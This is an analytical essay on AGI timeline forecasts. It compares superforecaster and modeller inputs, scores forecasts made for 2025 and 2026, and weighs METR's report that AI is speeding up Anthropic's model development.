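The evidence on transfer is divided, so both sides can defend their view. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of short, well-defined tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Models have done less well on longer work. On a set of projects meant to represent a month of office work, Fable completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, but the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

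All three results are compatible with either steady improvement at messy work or a long delay before AI masters it. Wiblin notes that no test yet shows whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on clean work or falling further behind. Forecasters therefore have to assume a rate of improvement, and those who assume a fast one will give similar AGI dates even if they have never read one another's work.

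Larger panels also show that the evidence doesn't lead everyone to forecast an early date. LEAP's experts answered in spring 2026, after useful coding agents arrived, and their median forecast was still around 2050. They may not have followed the technical evidence as closely as Wiblin or the AI Futures Project, so their later date could reflect less information as well as different assumptions.

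### Superforecasters' inputs in somebody else's model

Another way to separate evidence from assumptions is to run one group's inputs through another group's model. If the result matches the date the first group forecast, the inputs explain the disagreement. If it doesn't, the first group probably rejects some part of the model.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, replaced three inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors model with superforecasters' answers to similar questions from the 2022 tournament. Each question had answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters. Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of how much computation transformative AI would require, since the tournament had not asked about that.

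| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of computing for the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

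The replacement moved the median for transformative AI to about 2090. Cotra's median had been 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. Slower spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

Some of the differences came from the wording of the questions. The tournament asked about retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The tournament's question on algorithms covered only image classification, where progress is easier than in general AI. Algorithms were the only input on which the superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra did.

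The result matches some of the superforecasters' own answers but not others. The table combines figures from Hadshar's two analyses of the tournament.

| Superforecasters' own forecast | Their answer | Bio Anchors with their inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | about 20% |
| He affirms it by 2100 | 74.8% | about 60% |
| An AI passes a set of tests like Metaculus's | median 2060 | median about 2090 |
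| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has a comparable effect, by 2070 | 13% | about 35% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 3.75% | about 35% |

On the Bostrom question, the model comes close to the respondents' forecast for 2050. On the test-based question, its date is 30 years later than theirs, and on economic growth, its probability is more than nine times theirs. The questions cover different events, and the groups who answered them only partly overlap, so no single row is conclusive. The last two rows come from a survey after the tournament that offered no reward for accuracy.

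Hadshar's comparison emphasises the growth question because it defined transformative AI in the survey. Even so, the superforecasters' answers on AGI were inconsistent. About 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. Anyone trying to reproduce "their date" must first decide which answer represents what the superforecasters believed.

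Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the exercise with an Epoch AI model that estimates the compute requirement from how language models improve with scale instead of from biology.

| Inputs | Median | Chance by 2070 | That group's own chance of 15% growth by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 2036 | 76% | |
| XPT experts | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

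Replacing Epoch's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the chance by 2070 from 76% to 53%, but the superforecasters' own forecast was 3.75%. The inputs account for only about a third of the difference. Comparing against their 13% forecast for AGI instead raises that share only slightly. The rest comes from the model's other assumptions, differences between the events being forecast, or inconsistency in the superforecasters' answers.

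The assumed requirement, meaning how much computation is enough for AGI, also matters. With the superforecasters' inputs, the two models give dates 25 years apart. Hadshar notes that if the requirement is at the low end of its range, even the superforecasters' slow growth would be compatible with AGI very soon. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she again leaves the requirement aside, though she calls it a very important driver of the results. Changing only prices, spending and algorithms can't resolve a disagreement about the requirement.

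But the inputs did matter, and some of the superforecasters' inputs soon proved wrong. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. One team had argued that costs had been stuck around $10 million for years. Another pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and some forecasters wondered whether researchers had recently spent so much just to show off. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was far above the 2023 estimate, so the early data did not support all of her inputs either.

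Evidence seems to have brought some forecasts closer together. Davidson's model gave a much earlier date once it used the faster measured growth, and a superforecaster who corrected the spending forecast would also get an earlier date from a compute model. But that superforecaster could still reject the assumption that more computation would lead to an AI that transforms the economy. Based on comments made during the tournament, Hadshar thinks the superforecasters would probably have rejected some of Cotra's assumptions.

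### How independent were the three methods of August 2026?

Forecasts based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which is the best argument that the forecasts don't all rest on one assumption. Each measure could be wrong for a different reason. METR's time-horizon tasks may be unrepresentative, employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and revenue may rise because companies adopt AI faster, even if the models don't improve. If these errors were independent, the three measures would be unlikely to agree by chance.

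Kokotajlo has another reason to take the result seriously. According to AI Futures Project, he chose the inputs before calculating the dates, so he could not easily adjust them to make the dates match. The group admits that its members may still have favoured inputs that fitted their existing views. Lifland, by contrast, looked at the results of the simple speed-up calculation before choosing his own inputs for that method.

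Outside evidence gives some support to the speed-up estimate. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total effective output if the new code was as good and concise as the old. His calculation uses a count of code rather than employees' impressions, and it supports a coding speed-up at least as high as Kokotajlo's estimate of two. But the code came from the same company as the surveys, some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion, and no one else had checked his mathematics.

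The three methods overlap in more than the model they share. The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group found that the leading company's annual revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. It then assumed that revenue growth would slow to a factor of five to seven a year. The group also used Anthropic's version of the index to adjust coding speed-ups for an unusually strong model.

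Judgement can change these results considerably. If the Automated Coder required revenue to grow a hundredfold, growth of ten times a year would take two years to reach it, and six times a year would take just over two and a half. The required revenue is also a guess. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that competition could hold revenue down while AI improved, and that suppliers' financing could raise revenue without any improvement in AI.

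Kokotajlo's three methods agreed with one another, but his final date was more than two years earlier than Lifland's. If the measurements largely determined the dates, the two forecasters' dates should have been closer. Some of the agreement among Kokotajlo's methods may come from his choosing all three sets of inputs with the same general picture of AI progress in mind.

If the group's November interpretation of METR's report on Anthropic is right, all three methods underestimated the pace of progress, which would be some evidence that their errors are correlated. If that correlation were 0.8, the three methods would provide about as much information as 1.15 independent forecasts.

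### Which explanation fits better?

The case for shared evidence is strongest for coding automation. METR's time horizons, the amount of code companies merge, employees' reports and revenue all point to rapid improvement, and this evidence has led people with very different starting views to move their dates earlier. The Metaculus crowd doesn't assume that governments will leave AI alone, and its participants can reject any step in the models, yet their dates were close to the modellers' in late 2026. That would be surprising if the early dates depended entirely on one research group's assumptions.

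The agreement on AGI depends more on assumptions. Evidence that AI is replacing programmers is a much weaker guide to how soon it will manage a business, collect missing data from hospitals or learn an unfamiliar job. People who think those abilities will follow quickly get a date around 2030 from many different models, while those who doubt it can accept the same measurements and expect AGI decades later. The three August methods don't test this assumption, because they were built to date the Automated Coder.

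A correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between the main AGI forecasts therefore seems reasonable, though this range is a judgement, not a measurement. At those values, five forecasts carry as much information as 1.2 to 1.7 independent ones. Their agreement should move someone's estimate towards the early 2030s somewhat more than a single good forecast would, but much less than five independent ones would.

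## Which forecasts have held up so far?

Nobody can judge the accuracy of an AGI date before AGI arrives, but many of the people who gave one also made predictions for 2025 and 2026. Their forecasts of AI's test scores were mostly close for 2025 and far too low for 2026, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue in both years. Most correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

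### Predictions for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked people to predict where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 participants' answers. Half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040, so the group's dates were unusually early.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
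|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real Python programs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
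| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Many participants expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, because these would attract scrutiny.

The RE-Bench result also gives an early check on AI 2027, which projected from a fitted curve that the record score would reach 1.5 in 2026. The score rose by about 0.5 during 2025, and at that rate it would pass 1.5 in roughly September 2026.

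The survey's forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many participants expected it to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, since OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure still gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

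The survey's participants also forecast whether OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangers would rise. The median probability was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. These forecasts scored 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to say much about the forecasters' skill.

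People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Predictions for 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters. He had joined the panel in August 2025, a few months after publishing an article in which he gave AGI a significant chance of arriving by 2030.

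| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competition programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
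| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LEAP panel did much worse on FrontierMath than AI Digest's participants. The participants predicted the end-of-2025 score almost exactly, a year in advance. Most of the LEAP panel later expected the score at the end of 2026 to be lower than the end-of-2025 score. Following AI closely seems to have helped with this question, even if predicting an early AGI date did not.

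Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts were less far off. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster rate did last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. Second, he thought about benchmark gains in percentage points. After a score rises from 2% to 4%, an equal advance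 would take it closer to 8% than to 6%, so going from 10% to 20% takes less progress than it seems to.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, and had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

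The survey series' 28-year error on one question is some reason to distrust its late dates for other kinds of work, because the researchers evidently misjudged which abilities would come late. But mathematics may be the subject where pessimistic forecasts were most likely to be wrong, since proofs are easier to check than most work and training on checkable answers has produced the fastest gains.

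### How close was AI 2027?

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compared the scenario's predictions with events in August 2026 and concluded that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had described. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made. Its revenue forecast for the largest AI company in September 2026 was too low, at $38 billion a year. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

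In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of that pace, it would arrive between June 2027 and early 2028. Kokotajlo's August median for the slightly easier Automated Coder is November 2027, which falls within that range. Lifland's is January 2030, about two years after the range ends.

So far, only the less remarkable part of the scenario has been tested. For the period up to August 2026, it described better coding agents, rising revenue and heavier spending on data centres, all continuations of existing trends. It differs from more cautious forecasts in claiming that AI will then greatly speed up AI research. METR's report on Anthropic was the first detailed outside check of that claim.

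### METR's report on Anthropic

Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

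The result depends on the choice of models and methods. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace.

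METR's best guess is that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of the missing material had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the argument. Lorica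 (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's own access was also limited, since its staff could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

If METR is right, AI has sped up research more than even the most aggressive forecasters expected. A doubling of which AI causes 80%, on a logarithmic scale, is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the effect of AI on research is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and they moved their dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. This is consistent with their August finding that events were behind the scenario, because that comparison covered many of its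 predictions and this one covers only how much AI speeds up research.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

AI would have to make researchers far more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. Because training runs are not growing any faster than before, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

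Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the researchers' output, so making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the output. A company working at this pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and after allowing for that, Cotra estimates that output would have to rise roughly tenfold. AI would then be helping Anthropic about as much as if every employee could think, read, talk and type ten times as fast.

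Anthropic's employees reported a similar speed-up, about 12 times, in October, but they did so by reacting with emoji in informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

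METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from one model to another, but the experiment covered only one task and had no group working without AI, so it can't confirm or rule out a tenfold total speed-up.

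### Would more computing power explain it?

Tadepalli thinks a speed-up of seven times or more is implausible, partly because it would mean Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than its best models. He also suspects that the wording of the polls affected the answers. Employees who say AI makes them 12 times as productive might hesitate to say it makes them 1,100% more productive, though the two mean the same thing.

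His alternative explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the power used for research. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he uses an equation from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

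For algorithms to improve three times as fast, AI has to make researchers about 7.4 times as productive if research compute stays on its old trend, but only three times as productive if compute also triples relative to that trend. The smaller productivity increase is much easier to believe.

When a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to give them more chips, since otherwise they have to wait to test their ideas. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased researcher productivity and compute in the same proportion. Under the equation, AI then accounts for 55% of their combined effect and compute for 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same way attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

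The calculation holds only if extra chips cost about the same however many Anthropic wants. Tadepalli accepts that this is probably false, because the company must buy them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If each doubling of research compute multiplied the cost of additional compute by about 2.5, Anthropic would add much less and AI's share could return to 80%. He thinks such a steep rise is unlikely.

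Public spending figures don't settle the question. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But the fourfold annual growth rate is an average over about three years, and the total doesn't separate experiments from training or from serving customers. A modest increase in research compute couldn't explain everything either. In Greenblatt's model, doubling research compute relative to its trend, with no other change, makes overall progress only 1.24 times as fast.

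Whether AI or compute caused the acceleration may matter less to a forecaster than it seems. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still the original cause, and the acceleration can continue as long as the company can find more chips. METR foresaw no serious shortage of computing power for experiments in the next 12 months. Tadepalli's explanation becomes more important after that, because the supply of chips can't keep growing at the present rate.

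He also points to Google DeepMind, which he and many others had thought was falling behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research. Its newest Gemini models have since caught up on public benchmarks. That would be hard to explain if AI's help with research now decided which lab leads, though DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

### Faster AI research and wider ability

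More computing power could explain the speed-up, but it doesn't affect Tadepalli's other main objection, that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon be able to do everything else. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, and METR says its connection with broader ability is uncertain. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate even AI research.

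Mowshowitz expects broader capabilities to follow quickly once AI takes over AI research. He thinks people who changed their minds because of the report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing this pace. But he worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. The report doesn't settle whether he or Tadepalli is right, because it describes a company where people still do the most important parts of the research.

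### What the record implies for AGI dates

Someone who predicts benchmark scores well probably understands how fast AI is improving at tasks with checkable answers. An AGI date also depends on how well those scores indicate AI's ability at other work, which none of the scored questions tests directly. In an example from Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, the first author of GATE, disagree less about future benchmark scores than about what the scores mean. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, and he could keep that forecast even if every benchmark rose as fast as Lifland expects.

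The small effects on GDP and jobs don't show which of the two views is right either, because both sides expected them. People who expect AGI late think the economy has hardly changed because AI can't yet do most jobs. In forecasts like AI 2027, AI companies first use their models to speed up their own research, and most of the economy changes little until shortly before AGI or even after it.

The record so far moves a forecast only a little, as a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose someone considers AGI by 2032 and AGI after 2045 equally likely and ignores the years between. They think benchmark progress as fast as that of 2026 had a 60% chance if AGI is coming early and a 30% chance if it is coming late, so seeing it doubles the odds of an early date. They think small economic effects had a 90% chance in the early case and a 95% chance in the late one, so seeing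 them lowers the odds by about 5%. Together, the two observations raise the probability of an early date from 50% to 65%. Anyone who thinks benchmark results are weak evidence about other work would choose closer values for the two benchmark probabilities and end up closer to 50%.

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people who expect AGI early predict, but useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey results mostly support him, except that revenue grew faster than either group expected. Even so, $100 billion a year is a very small part of what the world pays for mental work, and companies can earn it from a few kinds of task that AI does well.

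Some expert forecasts of AI progress have been too late, but it is unclear how much to correct the experts' AGI dates for this. Most LEAP panelists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours at the end of 2026, about 16 months after Todd joined the panel, but it took only about eight months. Halving the experts' wait for AGI in the same way would move their median from 2050 to 2038. However, they gave that median in spring 2026, when several of these errors were already visible, so they may have allowed for them. The errors may also differ in size between software tasks and nursing management or law.
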